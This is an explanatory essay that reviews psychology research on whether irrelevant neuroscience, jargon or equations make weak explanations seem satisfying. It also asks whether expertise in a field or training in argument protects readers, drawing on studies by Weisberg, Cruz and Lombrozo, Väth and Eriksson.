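# Does expert training protect readers against explanations that only sound good?

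## What explanatory allure is and how it is measured

Explanatory allure is the appeal an explanation gains from features that don't make it better, which can include smooth wording, an irrelevant technical term or an irrelevant mention of the brain. Psychologists have measured it since 2008, mostly by asking people to rate short explanations of scientific findings, some of which contain irrelevant technical material. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil began an older line of work in 2002 on how people judge their own knowledge. People tend to overestimate how well they understand objects such as can openers and zippers, and they discover this when someone asks them to explain how the objects work.

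Laypeople make both errors. Training might prevent them, since a neuroscientist can tell when a remark about the frontal lobe explains nothing. But trained people also read a lot outside their field, where they may be more confident than laypeople. Whether training removes the errors, has no effect on them or makes them worse is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what researchers measure.

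### Explanation, satisfaction, fluency and reduction

An explanation here means an answer to a question about why or how something happens. A good explanation supplies a reason or a mechanism, while a circular one repeats the finding in other words, such as saying that a pill makes people sleepy "because it has a sedative effect." Rogers and Shulman (2025), in *Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’ — but misleading*, describe circularity as a conclusion that serves as part of its own premise. Studies in this area usually use circular explanations as their "bad" explanations, which has the advantage that the flaw can be identified without settling any scientific question.

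Satisfaction is a reader's own report of how good an explanation seems, usually a single rating on a seven-point scale. It is a loose guide to quality. In *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018) list features that raise it, including greater length, a larger number of causes, an empty label for the phenomenon, and bogus mathematics in a paper's abstract.

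Processing fluency is the ease with which a reader takes in a text. Common words are easier to process than rare ones, and people often treat that ease as a sign that what they are reading is sound. Fluency is therefore one possible source of allure, but it would make technical language less alluring. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, review studies in which readers found texts less comprehensible when jargon replaced plain words, which some researchers attributed to the lower fluency of unfamiliar words. So readers can be drawn to a text because it is easy or because it is hard, and someone who has learned to distrust hard texts may still be misled by an easy one.

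Reductive information comes from a more basic science than the one in which the question arose. In the usual ordering, social science rests on psychology and psychology on neuroscience, with biology, chemistry and physics further down. Reduction can explain things, as when a chemist accounts for a molecule's behaviour by its atoms, provided that the atomic version omits nothing. It explains nothing when it only translates a claim into lower-level terms. Weisberg and colleagues give the example of a text that turns "how people process faces" into a remark about how the fusiform face area, a region of the brain, responds to faces.

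The preference for reductive material is not silly in itself. When the same researchers asked 82 people which methods would help scientists answer questions in five sciences, people mostly chose methods from the field in question or from the next more fundamental field. They were somewhat more likely to choose neuroscience methods for psychology questions than to choose methods from the next more fundamental field for questions in the other sciences.

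### The standard experiment

In 2008 Deena Skolnick Weisberg, Frank Keil and three colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation, and asked how satisfying the explanation was. In a two-by-two design, the explanations were either good or circular, and either included neuroscience or did not. Neuroscientists agreed that the added neuroscience did not explain why the findings occurred.

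The item that has become the usual specimen is the "curse of knowledge". Researchers drew up a list of facts that about half of people know. Subjects marked the facts that they knew themselves and then estimated what share of other people would know each one. Someone who knew that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess 80 per cent, when the true figure was 50. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, reprint the item with light edits. In paraphrase, its four versions are these:

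| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| **Good** | People find it hard to leave their own point of view, so they credit others with what they know themselves. | Brain scans trace the curse to frontal-lobe circuits that play a part in self-knowledge. People find it hard to leave their own point of view, so they credit others with what they know themselves. |
| **Circular** | People make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves. | Brain scans trace the curse to frontal-lobe circuits that play a part in self-knowledge. People make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves. |

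The good version gives a cause, a failure to switch perspective, that predicts the direction of the error. The circular version restates the finding without the direction. The sentence about brain scans is the same in both rows. It places the curse in the brain, which nobody doubted, and doesn't help explain why people guess too high rather than too low.

The brain sentence may not be entirely irrelevant. In its original wording, the curse happens "because of" the circuitry, which is a causal claim in grammar if not in substance. A generous reader might also take the mention of self-knowledge as a hint that people judge others by consulting themselves, which would be a small part of the good explanation. Weisberg and colleagues acknowledge that material experts call irrelevant may still have improved the explanations a little. That possibility is hard to rule out completely when the added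 material uses real scientific terms.

Length is a simpler confound, because adding neuroscience makes the text longer. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested for it with 322 people and found that length and neuroscience each raised satisfaction independently. Väth and colleagues avoided another confound by putting the neuroscience in a separate sentence, so that the wording of the explanation itself is the same with or without it.

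Researchers calculate two quantities from the four average ratings. The allure effect is the increase in ratings when irrelevant material is added, and researchers can measure it separately for good and circular explanations. The good-bad gap is how much higher readers rate good explanations than circular ones, and it measures how well they tell the two apart. The 2008 experiment found both in laypeople. They rated good explanations higher than circular ones with or without irrelevant neuroscience, but adding it raised their ratings, especially of circular explanations.

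Experimenters also have to choose whether each participant sees texts both with and without the added material (a within-subjects design) or only one kind (a between-subjects design). Between-subjects results are probably the better guide to ordinary reading, because someone reading a magazine article sees only one version of an explanation and can't compare it with a plainer one.

### How large the effect is in laypeople

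The best single estimate comes from *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023), which pooled 60 experiments with 13,088 participants. The experiments compared how neuroscience and other information influenced ratings or judgments, including the verdicts of mock jurors. The average effect was a Hedges' *g* of 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.31. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two means in standard deviations, so the average rating with neuroscience is at roughly the 60th percentile of ratings without it. On a seven-point scale with the usual spread of such ratings, the difference is under half a point.

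Results vary widely around the average. Bennett and McLaughlin estimate that about 87 per cent of this variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance in sampling. Their prediction interval, the range in which a new experiment's true effect would probably fall, runs from −0.22 to 0.72, so a well-conducted new study could find a large effect, none at all or a modest reversal. They also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with null results are probably missing from the literature, so 0.25 is more likely to be too high than too low.

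Some of the variation is systematic. Effects were stronger in within-subjects experiments than in between-subjects ones, and stronger for text than for pictures of brains. They were also stronger when people rated their satisfaction or their own understanding than when they gave verdicts or judged how convincing something was. Allure in this sense mostly affects people's feeling of having understood, and seems to affect their later decisions less.

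It is less clear whether the effect is specific to neuroscience or occurs with any reductive information. *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* reported it in several sciences, wherever an explanation referred to smaller components or more fundamental processes. In 2016 Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor used the four-version design in six fields, from social science to physics, taking the irrelevant material each time from the next more fundamental science. This material raised ratings across the sciences, and somewhat more when neuroscience was added to psychology.

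Other researchers have since had trouble reproducing this effect. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) ran three online experiments with similar and in some cases identical materials. They preregistered all three, committing to a plan before collecting the data, and did not find the effect. They suggest that it may be weaker than psychologists had thought and may be changing over time. A conference abstract by Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023), *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes on Credibility*, apparently covers the same experiments and also reports no difference between politicised and neutral topics, or between conservative and liberal readers.

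Another failed replication deserves less weight. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists an attempt at the 2016 study in which the reductive material made no significant difference (p = .376). The attempt comes from *Eleven years of student replication projects…* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023), a collection of 176 replications by students in a graduate methods course, of which 49 per cent succeeded. Good explanations did not significantly beat bad ones either (p = .062), although the original study had found that difference to be particularly strong. A sample that barely distinguishes good explanations from circular ones is poorly suited to detecting a subtler bias. The preregistered experiments are harder to dismiss, and on present evidence the reductive version of the effect is doubtful as a general rule about laypeople.

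### Why empty detail satisfies

Cruz and Lombrozo offer a possible explanation for why the effect appears in some cases and not others. They ran nine online experiments with 6,698 participants. Nearly all of the experiments tested jargon in explanations of unfamiliar things, such as why crushed candy gives off sparks, how crystals form in wine, and how burning scented candles might cause bladder cancer. Most of the jargon was also reductive, since it named molecules or particles.

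In the first experiment, 737 people each read three circular explanations. The plain version of the one about candles attributed bladder cancer to changes in how bladder cells replicate. A second version added in brackets that the change was to "base excision repair", one of the ways cells mend their DNA. A third replaced plain words with the jargon and kept the length the same. On a scale from 1 to 7, plain circular explanations averaged 2.81 for satisfaction. Adding jargon raised satisfaction by 0.68 points (confidence interval 0.51 to 0.84), and substituting it for plain words raised satisfaction by 0.40, so length cannot fully explain the effect.

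Cruz and Lombrozo then repeated the experiment with complete explanations, which traced each step: the candles release chemicals, these attach to genetic material and damage it, and the damaged cells multiply out of control. Plain complete explanations averaged 4.40. Added jargon lowered that average by 0.08, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and substituted jargon lowered it by 0.39. Explanations with a partial mechanism also gained nothing from jargon. Jargon closed a little over two fifths of the gap in average ratings between plain circular explanations and plain complete ones, although different people rated the two kinds.

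In most conditions, however, readers rated explanations with jargon as harder to understand, including the complete ones. They gave the plain circular explanations 4.25 for comprehensibility but 2.81 for satisfaction, which suggests that fluency alone did not make them satisfying.

Cruz and Lombrozo explain this in terms of gaps. On their account, even a layperson notices that a circular explanation lacks a reason, but assumes that an authoritative term supplies one. A complete explanation has no such gap, so jargon there is only a nuisance. To test the idea, they asked 1,014 people to rate how far each explanation had gaps, meaning that it lacked information a complete explanation would need. Jargon made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps, and this perception statistically accounted for somewhat more than half of jargon's effect on satisfaction. However, people gave both ratings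 on one page, so a single overall impression may explain both.

A rival explanation is that jargon makes the writer look like an expert, and readers find experts' explanations more satisfying. Jargon did make the source seem more expert for both complete and circular explanations, but it raised satisfaction only for the circular ones.

Invented words had the same effect. A further experiment replaced "hydrolysis" with "dryholysis" in an explanation about food waste, and circular explanations with such nonsense words still seemed more satisfying than plain ones and seemed to have fewer gaps. "Dryholysis" conveys no chemistry, which addresses the concern that the added material had improved the explanation. The result held again with 1,012 people who read the texts as social media posts and saw either jargon or plain wording, never both, so it does not depend on comparing the two.

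Such readers would not necessarily be irrational. As Cruz and Lombrozo say, a reader may treat an unknown term as a placeholder for understanding that somebody else has, which is often sensible because people specialise. This fails when the term adds nothing to the explanation and the reader cannot tell.

The account also bears on the replications. A test for a general effect of technical material averages over good and bad explanations. If only the circular ones gain, the average effect is about half the effect on them alone, and easier to miss. This may partly explain why Wilson and colleagues found no effect, though not why the 2016 study found one. The jargon still worked in data that Cruz and Lombrozo began collecting in December 2023, which counts against the suggestion that the effect is fading.

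Jargon swayed people less after they had to explain the matter themselves. In one experiment, participants rated an explanation, tried to answer a follow-up question whose answer appeared only in the complete version, and rated the explanation again. Jargon's advantage for circular explanations shrank by 0.41 points. In another, 512 people wrote their own explanations. Their satisfaction with the jargon versions then fell by 0.42, while their satisfaction with the plain ones rose slightly. By the published coefficients, jargon's advantage dropped from about 1.1 points to about 0.5.

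All of this concerns laypeople who assumed that the jargon was legitimate and relevant. Cruz and Lombrozo expect that a better-informed or more sceptical population might question that assumption. Knowledge and scepticism could therefore each protect readers, and someone could have one without the other. A molecular biologist knows that mentioning base excision repair does not by itself connect a candle to a tumour. A person who knows no biology but habitually asks what each part of an argument contributes might still notice that the term adds nothing.

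### The illusion of explanatory depth

The illusion of explanatory depth concerns readers' own understanding rather than their judgement of someone else's explanation. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002. They first taught participants a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge. Participants used it to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as can openers and zippers. For four of these, they then wrote a step-by-step causal account, answered a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could get right, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

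Across several variations of the procedure, people rated their causal understanding lower after producing the explanations than before. They overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. This difference suggests that the drop was not just regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the average when measured again, which should have lowered ratings about as much for facts as for mechanisms.

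*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests one reason people overrate their understanding of mechanisms in particular: the word "work" is ambiguous. A person who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not how it uses radio waves. Someone who can operate a device may therefore answer a question about its use when the researcher is asking about its parts and causes. If so, some of the fall in ratings comes from people realizing what they were asked, and the drop is only an approximate measure of ignorance. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, adds that people may count whatever they could easily look up as their own knowledge, a cause that has grown with search engines and AI systems.

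Calibration is the match between how well people think they understand something and how well they do. The illusion is one failure of calibration, in which people overestimate their understanding. Cruz and Lombrozo measured calibration differently, and their results show that it has more than one part. They had people who wrote explanations predict how good others would think those explanations were, and a separate group of 421 then rated them. Participants in every condition underrated their own explanations, although the researchers had expected those who read jargon to overrate theirs.

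In an unplanned exploratory analysis, the researchers asked instead whether people who expected high marks got them. More than three quarters of those who had read jargon could not reproduce it in their own explanation. In this group, predictions made before writing had almost no relation to the marks (a correlation of 0.06). Predictions made after writing were better but still poor (0.16).

### Three meanings of protection

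When someone says that training protects a reader, they could mean that it makes the allure effect smaller, that it widens the good-bad gap, or that it improves calibration. These can come apart, and for the allure effect and the gap a line of arithmetic shows how. Write G and B for the average ratings of plain good and plain circular explanations, and *a* with a subscript for the lift that irrelevant material gives to each kind. The gap once the material is in place is then

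(G − B) + (*a*<sub>G</sub> − *a*<sub>B</sub>).

If the material raises ratings of both kinds of explanation equally, the gap between them stays the same, however large the increase. If it raises ratings of only the circular ones, as jargon did in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, the gap shrinks by the size of the increase.

In an invented example, an untrained reader rates explanations on a scale from −3 to +3. Without any mention of the brain, good explanations get 1 and circular ones get −1, and adding a sentence about the brain raises either rating by half a point. If training moves the plain ratings to 2 and −2 but the brain sentence still adds half a point, the gap between good and circular explanations has doubled and the allure effect is unchanged. If training instead leaves the plain ratings where they were but the brain sentence no longer adds anything, the allure effect is gone,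 but the reader is no better at telling good explanations from circular ones. A third kind of training might only make the reader harsher, lowering every rating by a point. That reader has gained neither kind of protection, but would seem to have gained some to anyone who saw only the ratings of circular explanations with neuroscience in them.

The allure effect can also be too low. Below zero, it becomes a penalty, and a reader who marks down every text that mentions the brain will underrate good explanations that happen to include an irrelevant remark about it.

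Satisfaction ratings don't measure whether readers know the limits of their own understanding, so calibration has to be measured differently. The experimenter has to ask people how well they understand something, then check by having them explain it, testing them on it or having others judge the result. A reader might learn in training to ignore irrelevant neuroscience and, over the same years, become overconfident about neuroscience. An experiment in the 2008 style would detect only the improvement.

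## The case that knowing a field protects its readers

A reader who knows what a technical term means can check what it adds to an explanation. For example, one remark traces the curse of knowledge to circuits in the frontal lobe. The frontal lobes make up about a third of the human cortex and play a part in most tasks that call for judgement, so a neuroscientist learns almost nothing from the remark about how people estimate what others know. She can also see that naming the parietal lobe instead would explain just as much about why their estimates are too high. She can then ignore the remark and judge the explanation by the rest of it.

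A layperson can't do this, because for all he knows a different region would have produced a different error. Cruz and Lombrozo's account also suggests that expertise protects readers. On their account, readers assume that an unfamiliar term stands in for a missing reason, but an expert knows that no reason is there.

The view is more plausible if knowing a field means more than knowing its vocabulary. In one of their 2015 experiments, Weisberg and colleagues compared explanations that used neuroscience jargon with explanations that mentioned brain processes in simple words. The 159 participants responded to both alike. They already understood the simple words, so learning the jargon would not have helped them. They presumably lacked a sense of which questions a fact about the brain can answer, which people get from studying the subject.

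If this is right, the allure effect should shrink as readers know more, and disappear among those who know enough. But the argument implies nothing about the good-bad gap. Circularity is a fault in an explanation's form, and a layperson can see it in plain wording, so it isn't obvious that neuroscientists should be better at spotting it when the text contains no neuroscience.

### Novices, students and experts

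Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, tested three groups: 81 novices with no special training, 22 students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience, and 48 experts who worked or trained in neuroscience. The students rated explanations both before and after the course. Each novice and expert saw both good and circular explanations, either all with neuroscience or all without it. Because there were so few students, each of them saw all four kinds.

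These are the average ratings of the novices and experts, on the scale from −3 to +3:

| | Good, plain | Good, with neuroscience | Circular, plain | Circular, with neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Novices** | 0.86 | 0.90 | −0.73 | 0.16 |
| **Experts** | 0.41 | −0.22 | −1.07 | −0.87 |

Novices disliked circular explanations but mildly approved of them when a sentence about the brain came first. With that sentence added, experts' ratings of circular explanations rose by 0.20, which Weisberg and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. Experts' ratings of good explanations fell by 0.63, a statistically reliable drop.

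Like the novices, the students gave explanations undue credit for including neuroscience, and the course did not detectably change this. The result counts against the idea that a little knowledge gives a little protection, but it is compatible with protection that requires more knowledge than one course provides. An introductory course may also be a poor test, because students spend much of it learning which brain regions are active in which tasks and could easily come to think that explanations in neuroscience consist of naming a region. With 22 students, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a change in ratings only if it was at least about 0.6 standard deviations of the students' individual changes.

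The expert sample has a similar weakness. Its 48 people were split between texts with and without neuroscience, leaving about 24 in each group. An experiment of that size would miss an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, the average across published experiments, about six times in seven. So although neuroscience did not reliably change experts' ratings of circular explanations, it could still have an allure effect of ordinary size on them. The result probably does rule out an effect as large as the novices' 0.89 points.

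The blogger Neuroskeptic, in a critique for the magazine Discover, pointed out that the experts' mean age was 27, against 20 for the other two groups, so many of them must have been near the start of their careers. Their youth is not much of a problem for the view that training protects readers, and might even help it, since it would mean that a few years of graduate work are enough. Neuroskeptic also questioned comparing the groups at all, and this objection is harder to answer. The groups may have differed in education, intelligence, interests and beliefs as well as in knowledge of neuroscience, and any of these could explain why they rated the texts differently. People who go on to study neuroscience may have been harder to impress with talk of the brain before they started.

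General education, at least, seems an unlikely alternative explanation. In their 2015 experiment on length, Weisberg and colleagues recruited some participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half of these people reported an advanced degree and nearly all had been to college. Neuroscience still raised ratings in the combined sample, and the best-fitting statistical model did not include a difference in the size of this effect between these workers and undergraduates. The other differences remain, and the way to deal with them is to follow the same people through their training. In the 2008 paper, Weisberg and colleagues did this with only one group, and those 22 students did not change.

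### Whether the experts' penalty is an error

Weisberg and colleagues' experts look well protected if one considers only whether adding neuroscience improved their opinion of bad explanations, but it narrowed the gap between their ratings of good and circular explanations about as much as it did for novices. The gap fell by 0.85 points for novices, from 1.59 to 0.74, and by 0.83 for experts, from 1.48 to 0.65. Even without the neuroscience, the experts were no better than the novices at separating good explanations from circular ones.

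The gap between ratings of good and circular explanations can shrink because the circular ones rise or because the good ones fall. With neuroscience added, novices raised their ratings of the circular explanations and left the good ones unchanged, while experts mostly lowered their ratings of the good ones. Weisberg and colleagues tested the interaction of quality and neuroscience separately in each group, so they did not estimate whether the gap shrank more in one group than in the other. The reductions of 0.85 and 0.83 are nearly equal, but they come from subtracting published averages, and in samples this small the true difference could be considerable in either direction.

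The experts were arguably right to mark the good explanations down. The original wording gave neuroscientists a sound reason joined to an unsupported causal claim about the frontal lobe, and a teacher would take marks off for that in an exam. Weisberg and colleagues read the ratings this way in 2015, writing that the experts judged the neuroscience to have made the good explanations worse.

This may be correct, but it makes experts the standard of quality in an experiment meant to assess their judgement. If whatever experts prefer is better, none of their ratings can be wrong, so the experiment can't test whether their expertise protects them.

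The defence also has trouble explaining the ratings of circular explanations. An irrelevant sentence is equally irrelevant whichever explanation comes after it, so marking down padding should lower the ratings of both kinds. If padding lowers a rating by 0.63 points, the experts' rating of the circular texts should have fallen from −1.07 to about −1.70, which the scale had plenty of room for, but it rose slightly. Perhaps experts who had already dismissed an explanation as empty didn't mark it down again for padding. A less flattering possibility is that the experts were as drawn to the neuroscience as everyone else, but also marked down any text that included it. When neuroscience was added, the change in the experts' ratings was 0.67 lower than the change in the novices' for good explanations (−0.63 against 0.04) and 0.69 lower for circular ones (0.20 against 0.89). Subtracting 0.68 from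 the novices' rating of every text with neuroscience would make their reactions almost identical to the experts'.

Such close agreement is partly luck, given the sample sizes, and it doesn't prove that experts work this way. It does show that the 2008 averages can't settle whether experts recognized that the neuroscience was irrelevant or had merely grown suspicious of neuroscience. An experimenter could separate the two by including some neuroscience that helps explain the finding. Experts who see what it contributes would rate that explanation higher, whereas suspicious ones would rate it lower along with the others. A version padded with irrelevant psychology would also show whether the experts objected to the neuroscience or just to the extra reading.

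Experts were still better off than novices when only the bad explanation was padded with neuroscience. Novices rated a plain good explanation 0.70 points above a padded circular one, and experts rated it 1.28 points above, so experts kept most of their usual gap while novices lost more than half of theirs. In 2015, Weisberg and colleagues had 255 people choose directly between good and bad explanations, and the participants generally picked the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. When only the good explanation was padded, novices rated it 1.63 points above the circular one and experts only 0.85. Experts' distrust of padding is therefore useful to the extent that bad explanations are the ones that get padded, which may well be true of newspaper articles but is less obviously true of journals, where good work is full of technical asides.

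### Six levels of expertise

Väth and colleagues ran a larger online survey, designed to compare levels of expertise directly. The 430 usable participants placed themselves on a scale from no high school diploma (level 0) to a postdoctoral, lecturing or professorial post in neuroscience or a related field (level 5). Each participant rated up to four explanations, one of each kind, in German or English. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that expertise would reduce the effect of neuroscience and widen the difference between good and bad explanations.

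The allure effect fell as expertise rose, and the probability of seeing so steep a fall by chance was below one in a thousand. The model estimates the odds that a rating will be above any given point on the scale. At the sample's average level of expertise, adding neuroscience raises the logarithm of those odds by 0.326. Each standard deviation of expertise above the average reduces this effect by 0.446.

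A note to the table of coefficients presumably contains an error. It gives "present" as the reference level for neuroscience, which, read literally, would make 0.326 the effect of leaving the neuroscience out. Adding neuroscience would then have lowered ratings among people without a diploma and raised them among professors. But Väth and colleagues write in the results that neuroscience went with higher ratings at lower levels of expertise, and in the discussion that experts rated circular explanations worse when they contained neuroscience. These statements can both be true only if 0.326 is the effect of adding neuroscience.

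With a mean expertise of 2.223 and a standard deviation of 1.454, the coefficients give the following effect of neuroscience at each level:

| Level | Participants | Change in log-odds when neuroscience is added |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no high school diploma | 37 | +1.01 |
| 1: high school diploma | 124 | +0.70 |
| 2: general university degree | 112 | +0.39 |
| 3: degree in natural sciences | 73 | +0.09 |
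| 4: PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | −0.22 |
| 5: postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | −0.53 |

For comparison, replacing a circular explanation with a good one raised the log-odds of a higher rating by 0.70, which doubles the odds. Among people whose education ended with high school, adding an irrelevant sentence about the brain therefore raised ratings as much as giving an actual explanation.

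The effect reaches zero where 0.446 times the distance above the mean equals 0.326. This happens 0.73 standard deviations above the mean, at about level 3.3, between a degree in natural sciences and a doctorate in neuroscience. If the errors in the two coefficients are independent, the uncertainty is about three quarters of a level either way. The estimate also assumes that the steps between levels are equal, so that going from a general degree to a science degree counts for as much as going from a doctorate to a professorship. Väth and colleagues made this assumption to keep the model manageable and saw no sign that it fitted the data badly. Any straight line that slopes downwards crosses zero somewhere, and the location of the crossing is less certain than the slope.

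The prediction about quality failed. Good explanations got higher ratings than circular ones at every level of expertise (0.89 versus 0.20 on average), but the difference did not reliably grow with expertise. Adding neuroscience did not reliably change the difference either. So in this sample, experts did not give neuroscience the undue credit that novices did, but they were not noticeably better at recognising a good explanation. Some people with years in academia rated circular explanations 2 or 3 out of 3.

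This differs from the 2008 results, in which neuroscience mainly made circular explanations more appealing to novices and good ones less appealing to experts. It reflects better on the experts in one respect, since people who simply object to padding would be expected to penalize padded texts of both kinds.

A nonsignificant result is weak evidence of no effect, though. Väth and colleagues had hoped for 1,000 participants but ran out of time and stopped at 584, of whom 154 gave no ratings. Only 84 of the rest had a doctorate or a post in neuroscience or a related field, and each of them gave at most four ratings. If expertise widened the gap by a modest amount, this survey would probably not have detected it.

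The fall in the allure effect is better supported, partly because the same survey found the effect among less educated participants. When experts ignore irrelevant material, that is evidence of protection only if laypeople are swayed by it, and in the three experiments by Wilson and colleagues they were not.

Participants chose to take the survey after finding links on social media, mailing lists and websites, and they reported their own qualifications. A neuroscientist who follows a link to a survey on the quality of explanations may think about explanations more than most of her colleagues do. A bigger problem is that the levels of expertise mix amount of schooling with subject. People at the top had more education than those below as well as training in neuroscience, while a historian with a doctorate would apparently have been placed at level 2 with anyone who had a general degree. The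 effect had almost disappeared by level 3, among people with science degrees who may not have studied the brain. The protection could therefore come from scientific training in general, from long education, or from whatever leads people to pursue either.

Ratings also vary with the text. Väth and colleagues found that average ratings varied across the 18 findings about as much as they did between good and circular explanations. In the 2015 study by Weisberg and colleagues, neuroscience clearly raised ratings for two of the four findings, hardly raised them for another, and lowered them slightly, though not significantly, for the last. The researchers had chosen these four because people in a pilot study consistently recognised the circular version as worse, yet in the main experiment the quality of the explanation barely affected ratings for one of them.

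The good explanations came from the original researchers or from psychology textbooks. An expert may know of objections to the textbook account, or of a better one, and so rate the "good" explanation lower. That would narrow her good-bad gap without her having been fooled, and it could be part of the reason why the experts in the 2008 study gave even plain good explanations only 0.41. The gap may therefore be a slightly unfair test of people who know enough to dispute the reason an explanation gives, though it is a fair test of laypeople, who only have to notice whether it gives one.

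Väth and colleagues also report results from a classroom. Almost every year from 2008 to 2022, Julia Fischer, one of the researchers, had second- and third-year biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen each rate one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation on a scale from −2 to +2. The paper gives two conflicting sets of averages for these 887 students. One set is nearly identical to the figures for the online survey, so a mix-up seems likely. In both sets, adding neuroscience lowered the rating of the good explanation by a little over half a point and barely changed the rating of the circular one.

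The 2008 experts showed the same pattern, but these students were undergraduates in neighbouring subjects. Two years of biology may be enough to make someone unimpressed by a mention of the frontal lobe, which would fit the online estimate. But the students also did the exercise in a lecture course on good scientific practice, which might make anyone more critical, and they all rated the same item. The results varied so much from year to year that the pattern only settled after about 400 ratings. Väth and colleagues attribute this to chance and warn against drawing conclusions from small samples. The warning does not fully apply to the 2008 paper, because each participant there rated 18 explanations, while each student in Göttingen rated only one.

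### A meaningless equation

Separating the effect of knowing a field from that of length of education requires comparing people who have studied different subjects for about as long. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) reports such a comparison among people with graduate training in six sciences and in philosophy. Eriksson (2012) had made a simpler comparison in *The nonsense math effect*, with mathematics as the decoration. He had moved from pure mathematics into social science and cultural studies in mid-career, and suspected that people there used equations to make papers look impressive.

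Eriksson recruited 200 Americans through Mechanical Turk, all of whom said they had a postgraduate degree and experience reading research reports. They read the abstracts of two real papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing among the Meriam, who forage in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects the job prospects of black and white applicants. Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random. The sentence, which he had adapted from a paper on reaction times, said the researchers had developed a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects" and included an equation. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

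For each person he subtracted the rating of the untouched abstract from the rating of the one with the equation. The ranges in the last column follow from his averages and standard deviations:

| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the equation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
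| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

The differences between fields would be unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = .006). On average, the equation did not raise ratings among people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, but it mostly did among the others. Eriksson's summary groups medicine with the unaffected fields, but a sample of 16 people is too small to support that. The confidence interval for the effect in medicine includes both zero and an effect as large as the one in the humanities and social sciences.

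These 200 people were also not researchers in the usual sense. Nearly nine in ten had a master's degree as their highest qualification, and they took part for half a dollar. People could have falsely claimed a degree to get the money. But false claims spread evenly across the fields would blur the differences between fields, so the true contrast may be larger than the one in the table.

Familiarity with research gave no protection. The equation helped at least as much with people who said they had read more than 100 reports as with those who had read 10 to 100. Presumably many of the frequent readers had learned what respectable papers in their subject look like, and such papers often contain equations.

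The abstracts came from anthropology and sociology, so the graduates in the humanities and social sciences were closest to the topic, yet the irrelevant equation impressed them. The mathematicians, scientists and engineers were mostly outsiders to the topic but were familiar with equations. If knowledge protects readers, it is apparently knowledge of the field the irrelevant material comes from. The neuroscience experiments made this hard to judge, because neuroscientists tend to know a fair amount of psychology too.

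Eriksson notes that he did not test whether mathematical training made the difference. People who choose technical subjects may differ from others in other ways, so he suggests that future experiments vary training in mathematics while holding everything else equal. His description of pure mathematics hints at what the training might do. He writes that reviewers in that field usually won't tolerate a sentence whose meaning is obscure, because authors are supposed to make everything clear to anyone who knows the concepts.

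That expectation could explain the result even if mathematical skill contributed little. Nobody needs algebra to notice that nothing else in an abstract about sharing turtle meat concerns sequential effects, or that the letters in the equation are undefined. A reader who is uneasy with equations may notice this too but blame her own ignorance, whereas a mathematician who can't follow the sentence concludes that it is nonsense. Part of what protected Eriksson's technical graduates may therefore have been a habit of not giving credit to statements they couldn't follow, which people could acquire without a degree in mathematics.

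## The case that training in argument protects readers in any field

Philosophy and logic courses teach students to ask what each step of an argument contributes, whatever the subject. A similar habit may have protected Eriksson's technical graduates, and it might help readers resist an empty technical term even from a science they don't know.

### Faults that show in plain words

The case for this view is that the bad explanations researchers write have faults in reasoning that a reader can notice without knowing the field. One text in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* describes male anole lizards, which bob their heads to attract females but also bob faster when they see another male and no female is present. The good explanation is that males are territorial and bob to threaten their rivals. The bad one is that males are looking for mates and that bobbing is common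 in the mating season. A reader who knows nothing about lizards can notice that looking for mates doesn't explain why a male bobs faster at another male.

A reader can look for irrelevance in much the same way, by deleting a sentence and asking whether the rest explains any less. In both lizard explanations, the researchers added that aggressive behaviour goes with raised testosterone. A reader who knows no endocrinology can see that, without this remark, the good explanation still gives the reason, which is that the males are threatening each other.

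Spotting a circular explanation takes some vocabulary, though. Anyone who knows the word "sedative" can see that "The pill makes people sleepy because it has a sedative effect" is circular. "The pill makes people sleepy because it is a hypnotic" is just as circular, since pharmacologists call sleep-inducing drugs hypnotics, but a logician who doesn't know this may think she has learned something about the pill. A reader trained in logic who doesn't know the field can also reject good explanations. A baker who says that bread rises because yeast ferments the sugar in the dough has left out that fermentation gives off gas. Other bakers fill in that step without thinking, but an outsider trained to look for missing steps may judge the explanation worse for the omission.

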